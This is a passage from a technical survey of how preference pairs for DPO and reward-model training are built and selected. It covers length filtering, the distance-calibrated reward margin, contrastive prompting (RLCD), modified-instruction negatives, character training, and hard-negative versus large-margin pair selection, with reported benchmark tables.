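Filtering pairs can also control a single irrelevant difference, such as length, without editing. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This limits the size of the length difference but not its direction, so if the chosen response is usually 20% longer, the model can still learn to write longer responses.

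*TD-DPO* (2026) changes the loss instead. It gives more weight than usual to the tokens that differ between the two responses and less to the tokens they share. The lower weight should reduce how much DPO lowers the probability of correct words that follow the first difference, such as the "28" after "31". The paper reports better results than its baselines in dialogues for autism therapy, where the aim was to stop the model from agreeing with false claims. Its pairs are hardly minimal either, with an average similarity of 47% in one group and 26% in the other.

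### A ratio of quality gap to distance

Instead of editing responses, a developer can look for pairs that are already close in wording and far apart in quality. Huang and Goyal proposed the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) for this purpose:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward-model margin, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference in log-probability under the reference model. The numerator represents the differences that training should teach, and the denominator represents all differences. For margins this small, the numerator is close to a quarter of the margin.

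Suppose response A is the best of three, B is second and C is the worst. The last row of the table adds a near-copy of A with a slightly lower score.

| Pair | Margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.040 | 400 | 100 | 2.0 |
| A over B | 0.030 | 200 | 50 | 3.0 |
| A over its near-copy | 0.002 | 5 | 1 | 7.1 |

The usual recipe would pick A and C, because their margin is largest. Without the near-copy, DCRM picks A and B, which have three quarters of that margin and half the distance. The near-copy pair has the highest DCRM, although its margin of 0.002 could easily be an error by the reward model. This weakness may rarely matter with five independent samples, but it would matter in a collection of edited pairs.

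Huang and Goyal trained three small models (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT) on datasets with different average DCRM. The correlation between DCRM and the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variation in results. The log-probability difference alone had a correlation of −0.55 and accounts for about 30%, so DCRM adds little to it. DCRM's correlation with gains was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations.

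The correlation also doesn't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of where the responses come from. Samples from the model being trained usually have the highest DCRM, because one model's answers resemble each other, but on-policy data may work well for other reasons. LLaMA-3.2-1B reached a win rate of 22.8% when trained on its own samples and 27.8% when trained on samples from the larger LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, even though its own samples had about twice the DCRM. The larger model presumably wrote better chosen responses, and DCRM doesn't measure how good the chosen responses are.

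Re-pairing the same responses avoids most of this problem. Huang and Goyal kept the existing pool of five samples per prompt and selected the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the largest margin. When the responses came from two models, they drew five from each and still took one response from each model. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
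|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Own samples | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Own samples | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Own samples | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |
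| Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 26.1% |

For LLaMA-3.2-1B's own samples, re-pairing lowered the margin by 15%, the edit distance by 18% and the log-probability difference by almost half. Across all results, the win rate never fell, and it rose by 1.8 points on average. No single result is convincing, but together they are fair evidence that accepting a smaller margin to get more similar responses helps.

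Huang and Goyal also trained LLaMA-2-7B on the closest pairs regardless of their quality margin. This raised its win rate only slightly, from 12.6% to between 14.0% and 15.9%, depending on the distance measure. The choice of distance measure mattered little when the margin was part of the ratio. In one setting, leaving out edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score.

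They also checked directly whether high-DCRM pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences. GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs from every dataset. In LLaMA-3.2-1B's own samples, 43% of these differences were in a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen response. Re-pairing raised the share only to 45%. The other 55% were still irrelevant or favoured the rejected response, so editing could improve the pairs far more than selecting from five samples does.

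### When answers from a stronger model make poor chosen responses

Both studies found that DPO worked badly when a stronger model wrote every chosen response and a weaker one wrote every rejected response. Training on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers lowered Llama-3-8B's score by at least 3 points, even at the best checkpoint. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, Gemma-2-9B wrote the chosen responses and Mistral-7B the rejected ones. LLaMA-2-7B's length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 13.3%, but its raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0% and its school mathematics score fell from 23.3% to 18.6%. LLaMA-3.2-1B started at 14.2%, but its result is unclear because one table gives 10.3% and another 17.8%.

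The trained LLaMA-2 model had picked up Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others marked bold text or bullet points. Something similar happened in mathematics, where human solutions were the chosen responses and LLaMA-2's own attempts the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model produced repetitive text full of digits and meaningless calculations. The runaway headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment arose in the same way, though those researchers had chosen the feature on purpose.

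When a reward model relabelled the same pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses by choosing the better one in each, the mathematics score after training rose from 18.6% to 22.2%. This may have helped because Gemma's style no longer predicted every label, because the reward model corrected pairs in which Mistral had written the better answer, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

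Geng and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with labels based on model size alone, and so did the developers of Olmo 3. One difference is that they took both responses from a single model family. Two Qwen models probably format their responses more similarly than Gemma and Mistral do, or GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, so style is a weaker clue to the label and more of the remaining difference between the responses is in quality. Revising a response has the same advantage over writing a new one.

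The starting model may matter too. The models that did badly in the two studies had already been through preference training by their developers. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3, which had been through SFT only and had more to gain, improved a lot, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, barely improved.

Neither explanation accounts for the failures that Curci and colleagues reported, in which both responses came from Qwen3 models and one of the trained models was OLMo 2 1B after SFT. Models in the same family evidently don't always share a style, particularly when one is capable and the other has 0.6 billion parameters. Olmo 3's developers paired models from that range that were even further apart in size, but they mixed those pairs with others labelled by a judge, so no one model's habits could predict the label across the whole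 dataset.

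## Pairs made by giving the model opposing prompts

A developer can also get a labelled pair without a judge or an editor by having the same model answer a prompt twice, once with an instruction to show some quality and once with an instruction to lack it. The first answer becomes the chosen response, and the second becomes the rejected one. The developer then deletes both instructions, leaving the original prompt and the two responses as training data. The approach assumes that a model can write a worse answer on request more reliably than it can recognise one afterwards.

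### How RLCD works

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) call their version reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*). They started with LLaMA-7B, a model with no preference training, and put a short description in brackets just before the assistant's reply. The positive prompt might contain "(harmless, helpful response)" and the negative one "(harmful, unhelpful response)". To strengthen the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns.

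They give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the responses don't differ in unrelated ways. They often found matching the wording more worthwhile than strengthening the contrast, because even small hints affected the model's responses.

Yang and colleagues then used the older pipeline instead of DPO. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores to train LLaMA-7B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

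They tested the method on three tasks, with about 40,000 prompts each. The harmlessness task uses conversations that often contain offensive or unethical requests, the helpfulness task uses requests for information or advice, and the third task asks for a story outline. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for outlines. For each task, they generated the data once with LLaMA-7B and once with LLaMA-30B, but always trained LLaMA-7B.

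RLCD was compared with two main baselines. In AI-feedback labelling, the data-generating model writes two responses to the same prompt and then picks the better one, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged. Context distillation is SFT on the responses to the positive prompts alone. The table gives RLCD's average score from human raters, who compared 200 outputs per task. The two models' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The figure in brackets is the share of 1,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD.

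| RLCD against | Data from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback labelling | LLaMA-7B | 5.62 (84.8%) | 5.88 (85.4%) | 5.97 (78.5%) |
| AI-feedback labelling | LLaMA-30B | 4.71 (60.3%) | 4.51 (47.8%) | 4.76 (35.9%) |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-7B | 4.51 (69.7%) | 5.73 (89.5%) | 5.67 (71.8%) |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-30B | 4.80 (64.5%) | 5.72 (74.9%) | 5.78 (62.2%) |

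RLCD's large lead over AI-feedback labelling nearly disappeared when the bigger model generated the data. With that data, GPT-4 preferred the AI-feedback model on outlines, although the human raters slightly favoured RLCD. RLCD's lead over context distillation held up better, but context distillation uses neither rejected responses nor reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

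In another control, more informative about the negative prompt, Yang and colleagues repeated AI-feedback labelling at the 7B size with both responses written under the positive prompt. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81% of cases on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness, so the positive prompt alone doesn't explain RLCD's advantage.

Length may explain some of RLCD's advantage. On helpfulness, with data from LLaMA-7B, its answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for AI-feedback labelling and 34 for context distillation, and none of the scores are adjusted for length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because with data from LLaMA-30B, RLCD's outlines were also much longer (139 tokens against 89) and GPT-4 rated them worse.

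### Whether two samples from one prompt are too close to label

Yang and colleagues argue that two samples from the same prompt are often so close in quality that a weak judge's errors outweigh the real difference between them. In one of their examples, a user wants to insult someone in public, and both sampled responses help. LLaMA-7B gave one a 58% chance of being better, and its preference was even weaker for more than half of its pairs.

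They support the argument with a simplified model in which response quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that depends on the prompt. A judge perceives each response's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The judge labels 75% of same-prompt pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of those whose true qualities differ by 0.2 or less.

With opposing prompts, the label doesn't depend on a judge. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the means under the two prompts. For a pair whose responses differ in quality by $d$, the ratio of the normal densities gives

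$$P(\text{label correct}) = \sigma(\delta\, d)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with $\delta$ setting its steepness. If $\delta$ is 3, about 98% of all labels are correct, but only 57.4% are correct on pairs whose two responses are within 0.2 of each other. Only about 1% of pairs made with opposing prompts are that close, compared with 11% of same-prompt pairs. So most of the gain in accuracy comes from producing fewer close pairs, and only a little from labelling them better. If $\delta$ is below about 1.1, the labels on close pairs are less accurate than this judge's.

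The prompts in the experiments seem to have been much weaker than that. Yang and colleagues checked their labels against a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

| Share of labels confirmed | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback labelling | 44% | 56% | 46% | 66% |
| Opposing prompts | 54% | 68% | 60% | 74% |

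In the simplified model, the figures for opposing prompts correspond to a $\delta$ between 0.14 and 0.91. The true values are probably higher, because the checking model makes mistakes too, but they are unlikely to be near 3.

The closeness of the pairs also can't explain why the judge was right less than half the time on harmlessness, because random errors on close pairs would lower its accuracy only to 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the worse one just because the question contains the word "harmful". They also point out that some of the judging instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

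To separate the effect of how the pairs were made from how they were labelled, Yang and colleagues kept the responses to the opposing prompts but had the judge label them. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of cases on harmlessness and 89% on outlines. The weak judge's labels therefore still worked less well than the original ones, even on pairs with a wider gap. With LLaMA-30B, the model trained on the original labels was preferred in only 55% of cases on harmlessness and 36% on outlines. RLCD is therefore most useful when no competent judge is available, which is a less common problem now than it was in 2023.

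Opposing prompts control the similarity between responses less tightly than minimal edits do. An edit can keep an irrelevant feature identical in both responses, while two prompts with matching wording only keep it equal on average. The responses in any one pair can still differ as much as any two samples. Random differences in length or topic mostly cancel across 40,000 pairs, but differences caused by the prompts, such as a more apologetic tone, remain.

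### Answers to a slightly different instruction

A developer can get a rejected response by asking a model for a good answer to a slightly different question, rather than for a bad answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to train a judge model. A language model first answers the original instruction, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a modified but closely related instruction and a high-quality answer to it. That second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction.

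For the calendar question, the modified version might ask about 3 March to 10 May. Its answer would be "March has 31 days, so 28 remain after 3 March. Adding the 30 days of April and 10 of May gives 68 days." This is fluent, correct for the modified question and in the same style as the chosen response, but it doesn't answer the user's question. A judge has to read the prompt to tell that it is the rejected response.

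The researchers applied this to about 20,600 reasoning prompts. For each pair, they sampled 15 written judgements from the judge model and kept one that agreed with the label, or dropped the pair if none did. This filter removes some wrong labels, such as those that arise when the modified instruction is so close to the original that its answer suits both. It must also remove some correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the current judge. They then trained the judge on the kept judgements and repeated the process with the improved version.

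Over five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same way on human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 gave 87.0%. On the same prompts, one round of training gave 83.8% with modified instructions and 80.7% when the model was asked directly for a bad answer. This fits the idea that subtler negatives teach more, but it is only one comparison and may not carry over from judges to models that write responses.

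*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a response that fails the user's instruction but would be right for a similar one, such as a good answer with three bullet points when the user asked for two. In the usual pair, a corrected version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. The paper adds a second pair with a new prompt that asks for what the model wrote, in this case three bullet points, and swaps the labels.

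After the swap, each response is chosen once and rejected once. If the reward depended only on the response, the updates from the two pairs would cancel at the start of training. The remaining update depends on the match between prompt and response, so style alone can't predict the label in these pairs. The method only works for failures of format, language or similar constraints. The researchers exclude responses with factual or logical errors, since nobody would want those under any prompt.

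They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs, with or without 282 swapped ones. On held-out swapped pairs, the share the model ranked correctly rose from 6.8% to 62.3%. In the third turn of Multi-IF, the original model scored 69.5%, the one trained on ordinary pairs 66.1%, and the one trained on both kinds 70.5%. On IFEval, the swapped pairs added 2.9 points in the main run, but only about 1 point in a check with three random seeds.

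### Pairs from a written character

A positive prompt can also describe a whole personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 11 characters, including a humorous, a poetic and a deliberately malicious one. Each description has about ten first-person statements. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, received the description as an instruction and wrote the chosen responses in character. The model to be trained answered the same prompts without the description, and its answers became the rejected responses.

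This method uses no negative prompt, so the model can't ignore or exaggerate one. The rejected responses are also on-policy. But the two responses in a pair come from different models as well as different instructions, so the trained model could lower its loss by imitating any habit of GLM-4.5-Air, whether or not that habit belongs to the character.

Different descriptions produced clearly different personalities, so the models learned at least some of the intended character. The results don't show how much of GLM's general style they also learned. Maiya and colleagues trained models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. After training on the "loving" character, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Either the shared character or the shared teacher could explain this convergence.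 Having the teacher also write the rejected responses, without the description, would distinguish the two explanations.

In experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, pairing answers a stronger model wrote from scratch with a weaker model's own answers hurt performance. Here the damage was small for most characters. With the "flourishing" character, which is ethical and candid, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1 to 3 points on each of five benchmarks, while Qwen 2.5 7B improved on four of them. The DPO loss included a small SFT term, which may have limited the damage.

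DPO was also only the first of two stages. Maiya and colleagues then trained each model with SFT on its own reflections and conversations in character. To test whether the character persisted, they had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second, then used a classifier to identify the character. For Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages, so the character was less robust when the model was trained only on the pairs.

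### Controlling how bad the rejected response is

The wording of the negative prompt affects both the quality gap and the similarity. Suppose we want responses that show their working clearly, and the positive prompt is "Answer correctly and show every step a reader needs." The table gives a mild and an extreme negative prompt, and a response to the calendar question that each might produce. The last column gives each response's Jaccard overlap with the usual chosen answer.

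| Negative prompt | Possible response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mild: "Answer correctly but leave out one step a reader needs." | "After 3 March, 28 days remain. That gives 38 days." | 0.47 |
| Extreme: "Answer as confusingly as you possibly can." | "Days? Who counts days! Calendars lie, and so might I!" | 0.09 |

The mild prompt produces a response that a model might write by accident, and its main fault is the missing step. The extreme prompt produces a response that is also wrong, off topic and strange in tone, so the preference label no longer reflects a difference in clarity alone.

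Yang and colleagues recommend a smaller difference between the opposing prompts for larger models. They expect a larger model's responses to vary less in quality and its judgements to be more accurate, so a smaller difference should be enough for reliable labels. They did not test this, and used the same prompts for both model sizes.

Finer control is possible during sampling. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares a small model before and after preference training. At each step it scores a possible next token $t$ by

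$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(t)} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{after}}(t)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary sampling from the trained model, and lower values exaggerate whatever preference training changed. The paper uses the method to generate higher-quality chosen responses. The reward-model scores of these responses stayed fairly high for $\alpha$ up to 0.5 and then fell sharply, while their length hardly changed. This is useful because quality can vary without length revealing the label.

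The same idea could set the strength of a negative prompt. A developer would average the log-probabilities from the plain prompt and the negative prompt, with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Suppose the wrong total, 48, has a probability of 0.02 under the plain prompt and 0.5 under the negative one, and the correct total has the remaining probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the wrong total has a probability of 0.125. Seven out of eight rejected responses would then contain the correct total, and the automatic label on those pairs would be arbitrary. When a fault is either present or absent, a weaker setting makes it less frequent without making it less severe. The method suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity or politeness.

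### How prompted pairs go wrong

The model may ignore the negative prompt and write two equally good answers. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) attributes this to models' limited understanding of instructions and to the randomness of sampling. A developer can detect the problem by having people or a strong judge rank a few hundred pairs without seeing the opposing prompts. If their rankings match the labels only about half the time, the prompts aren't working.

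The same paper scores each pair with the model itself, again using two contrasting prompts. One way to build such a score is to ask how much likelier each response is under the positive prompt $x_+$ than under the negative prompt $x_-$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_+)}{\pi(y_w \mid x_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_+)}{\pi(y_l \mid x_-)}$$

If the instructions have no effect on the model, each response is about equally likely under both prompts and the score is close to zero. A high score is less informative because it shows only that the responses fit their prompts, and an absurdly bad response may fit the negative prompt best.

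The opposite problem is that a model can overact the flaw it is told to show. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) trained models to counsel clients who argue against changing a habit. A counsellor can fail by giving in to the client or by confronting them. A strong model played a flawed counsellor and wrote examples of both failures. Models trained only on these scripted examples learned to rank the pairs with about 80% accuracy, but their own responses did not change.

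Before training, the three models gave in to the client in only 3% to 8.5% of their responses, and training against this had no effect. They were confrontational in 24% to 60% of responses, and training against confrontation changed their behavior. When a model would almost never write the rejected responses, training has little to correct. This may also have happened with the worst of 400 samples in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

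A developer can detect overacting by comparing the per-token probability of each rejected response under the plain prompt with that of the model's ordinary responses. If the rejected responses are far less likely, the model is overacting. Another warning sign is a training loss that drops almost to zero within the first few hundred pairs.

Surface cues are harder to notice because the labels can still be correct. In early tests, Yang and colleagues found that their model quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. To prevent this, they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts, but some repetition remained. On the harmlessness task, with training data generated by LLaMA-7B, only 66% of the three-word sequences in RLCD's outputs were distinct, compared with 97% for AI-feedback labelling.

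A simple classifier can detect such cues before training. It predicts whether a response is chosen or rejected using only the response's length and word counts. For a single cue, such as opening with "Sorry", the formula from Curci and colleagues gives the accuracy directly. After training, a list of the words whose frequency rose most shows whether the model learned the cue.

Training on pairs that contrast cleanly in one quality can still make a model worse in another. When Yang and colleagues used prompts that mentioned only harmlessness, the model often gave harmless replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. In the counselling study, training against confrontation made all three models worse at keeping the client's goal in view. Chen and colleagues define a confrontational response as one that always pursues that goal, so the rejected responses were strong in the quality that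 declined. Instructing a model to be more attuned to the client, without training it, did not cause this decline. Scoring both responses on the related quality before training would show whether the rejected ones are better at it.

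## Hard negatives and the selection of difficult pairs

Developers who train on only part of a preference dataset have to decide whether to keep the easy pairs or the difficult ones. The best-known argument for difficult examples comes from contrastive representation learning, in which researchers train a network to turn images or texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that related items end up close together. A training example has an anchor, such as a photograph of a face, a positive that matches it, such as another photograph of the same person, and one or more negatives that don't match. A hard negative is one that the network still places close to the anchor.

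### Hard negatives in contrastive learning

FaceNet, a face-recognition system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin published in 2015, learned from triplets of an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$. Its triplet loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ is a margin, set to 0.2. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.5. A negative at 1.2 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4. After some training, most random negatives are far enough away to give no loss, and only the hard ones still teach anything.

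Schroff and colleagues found that always picking the hardest negative could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. Collapse can lower the loss, because when all distances are zero the loss is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the negative at 0.3. They also warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples. They therefore used semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. In the example, the semi-hard negative is the one at 0.6.

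Most later work uses the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. It compares the positive with many negatives at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_i$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The gradient pushes each negative away from the anchor with a strength proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.1, three negatives with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 receive about 98%, 2% and 0.03% of the push, while at a temperature of 1 they receive 47%, 32% and 21%. A low temperature therefore concentrates the loss on the hard negatives without the developer having to select them.

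Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested which negatives are needed to train an image network. The hardest 5% were enough to reach nearly full accuracy, but the very hardest 0.1% were unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2021) drew negatives with a probability that rises exponentially with their similarity to the anchor. This improved the embeddings, but concentrating more and more on the closest negatives eventually stopped helping. They suspected that the cause was false negatives, which are matching examples that training treats as non-matching.

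False negatives are a serious problem in text search because people label only a few of the passages that answer a question. In a manual check, the 2021 search paper RocketQA found that about 70% of highly ranked passages without a positive label were correct answers or highly relevant. Using these unlabeled passages as hard negatives lowered search quality from 33.3 to 26.0, on a scale where 100 means a correct passage always comes first. After a stronger model removed the likely false negatives, the score rose to 36.4.

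Recent embedding models still train on hard negatives but limit how hard they can be. NVIDIA's NV-Retriever (2024) discards candidates that score above 95% of the positive's score. Qwen3 Embedding (2025) ignores any negative whose similarity to the query exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1.

### From embeddings to preference pairs

With one negative, the InfoNCE loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big((s_+ - s_-)/\tau\big)$. This is the DPO loss, with the log of the probability ratio in place of similarity and $\beta$ in place of $1/\tau$. The prompt is the anchor, the chosen response the positive, and the rejected response the negative. A hard negative is then a rejected response whose implicit reward is close to or above that of the chosen response.

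Close preference pairs with the wrong label pose a similar danger to false negatives in search training, where a passage that answers the question is counted as a negative. The error is worse in a preference pair because the wrong label reverses everything the model learns from the pair. A search example with a false negative still contains a correct positive and many correct negatives.

DPO automatically focuses on hard examples less strongly than InfoNCE does. In the InfoNCE example, the negative at 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of the one at 0.5 from the first step. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, and that weight can at most double, so a developer who wants to concentrate on hard pairs from the start has to select them.

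An embedding network only has to place items relative to one another, so pushing a negative away has no harmful side effects. A language model has to write responses, and lowering the probability of a rejected response that is too similar to the chosen one can cause likelihood displacement. A reward model is more like an embedding network, since it scores responses without writing them, so hard pairs should be safer for training reward models than for DPO.

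### Selecting the smallest implicit-reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on hard pairs. They measure difficulty by the implicit-reward margin, or gap, which they calculate with a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on preferences. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps.

Their theoretical argument is that the DPO gradient is largest for pairs with a small gap. That is true when the gap is measured under the model being trained, but they measure it under the selector, so the selected pairs don't start with larger gradient weights than the others.

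They also rank pairs by the signed gap, so the first pairs selected are those in which the selector scores the rejected response higher. They call such gaps undesirable, though, because the labels may be wrong. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, as a reward model did in most of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues checked, every pair it selects has a negative gap.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on SHP, a collection of human preferences, and on the Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow collections. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each selection and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. The table compares the hardest 10% with a random 10% on two parts of that benchmark.

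| Dataset | Difficult chat, random | Difficult chat, hardest | Reasoning, random | Reasoning, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.6% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Skywork | 64.3% | 77.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 69.4% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 69.9% |

Hard pairs made the reward model better at judging difficult chat answers, by almost 14 points in one case. This is the effect expected from contrastive learning for a model that only has to rank. Hard pairs did not help with reasoning, and on RLHFlow they lowered the reasoning score by nearly 6 points. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs gave a better overall score than training on a random 10% on all four datasets, but it beat training on the full data only on SHP.

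The results for DPO are much weaker. Qi and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the hardest pairs beat training on random pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points on the four datasets. The hardest pairs also matched or beat the full data, but the random pairs came within 1.3 points of the full data on every dataset and beat it on Skywork. In this set-up, a tenth of the data works nearly as well as all of it, whichever pairs it contains, so the experiment is a weak test of which pairs are best.

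Selecting even harder pairs lowered accuracy. On SHP, the reward model reached 71.1% when trained on the hardest 15% of pairs and 70.6% on the hardest 10%, but only 62.8% on the hardest 5%. The size of the training set is unlikely to be the reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough for an accuracy of 75.9%. The pattern resembles what Cai and colleagues found with images, and wrong labels among the hardest pairs are a likely cause.

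Length explains part of the method's success. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses can have the most extreme gaps. The selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average. Selecting the longest pairs, regardless of gap, produced more than a quarter of the method's improvement over random selection. Dividing the gap by length lowered the accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2%.

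### Selecting the clearest pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, recommend the opposite, which is to choose pairs with large margins. They argue that label errors make a model underestimate the difference between good and bad responses, and that choosing these pairs compensates for this. They use two margins. One comes from a Skywork reward model, and the other is the implicit-reward margin of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they first trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset.

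In their main test, they removed extreme outliers, then trained another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 pairs with the highest margins, 2,000 with margins within 1 point of zero, or the 2,000 with the most negative margins. These are the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on summaries (TL;DR), on Anthropic's dialogues (HH-RLHF) and, for UltraFeedback, on the original AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
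|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model: highest margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward: highest margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit reward: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit reward: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
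| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs near zero were always worse than random ones, by 3 to 10 points. The most negative pairs were far worse, except under the reward model on HH-RLHF, where the drop was smaller. Ambiguous pairs and pairs with apparently reversed labels therefore had very different effects, although Qi and colleagues treat them as one group.

The training curves support the same conclusion. The loss fell quickly on pairs with the highest and the most negative margins, and stayed higher on pairs with margins near zero. The model therefore learns the labeled preference easily when the margin is strongly negative, even though that preference seems to be the wrong one.

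High margins are not reliably good either. On TL;DR, the pairs with the highest implicit-reward margins did much worse than random pairs, and on HH-RLHF the reward model's favourites did slightly worse. The two margins had almost no correlation with each other. Deng and colleagues therefore combine them. They convert each margin $m_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, by placing it on a straight line between a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit that depends on the data. Then they calculate

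$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

If the upper limit is 8, a margin of 7 becomes a probability of 0.9, a margin of 0 becomes 0.2 and a margin of −1 becomes 0.1. A pair with two margins of 7 gets a combined probability of 0.99. If one of the margins is 0 instead, the combined probability is 0.69, and if it is −1, 0.5. A pair ranks near the top only if both sources give it a large margin.

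Models trained on the 2,000 pairs with the highest combined probability scored 83.3% on TL;DR, 90.3% on HH-RLHF and 91.7% on UltraFeedback. The TL;DR result is hard to interpret, because it is far above the results of selecting by either margin alone and because training on the full TL;DR dataset did worse than training on a random sample of 2,000 pairs.

The results with larger models are less dramatic. Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 selected pairs, about 10% of the data, scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than when trained on all the data. Selection also helped when the model wrote new responses in each of three rounds of training. Keeping the clearest quarter of the resulting pairs raised the final score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 48.5%. One reward model had rated the responses in each discarded pair the best and worst of five samples,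 but many of these pairs were ambiguous by the combined measure.

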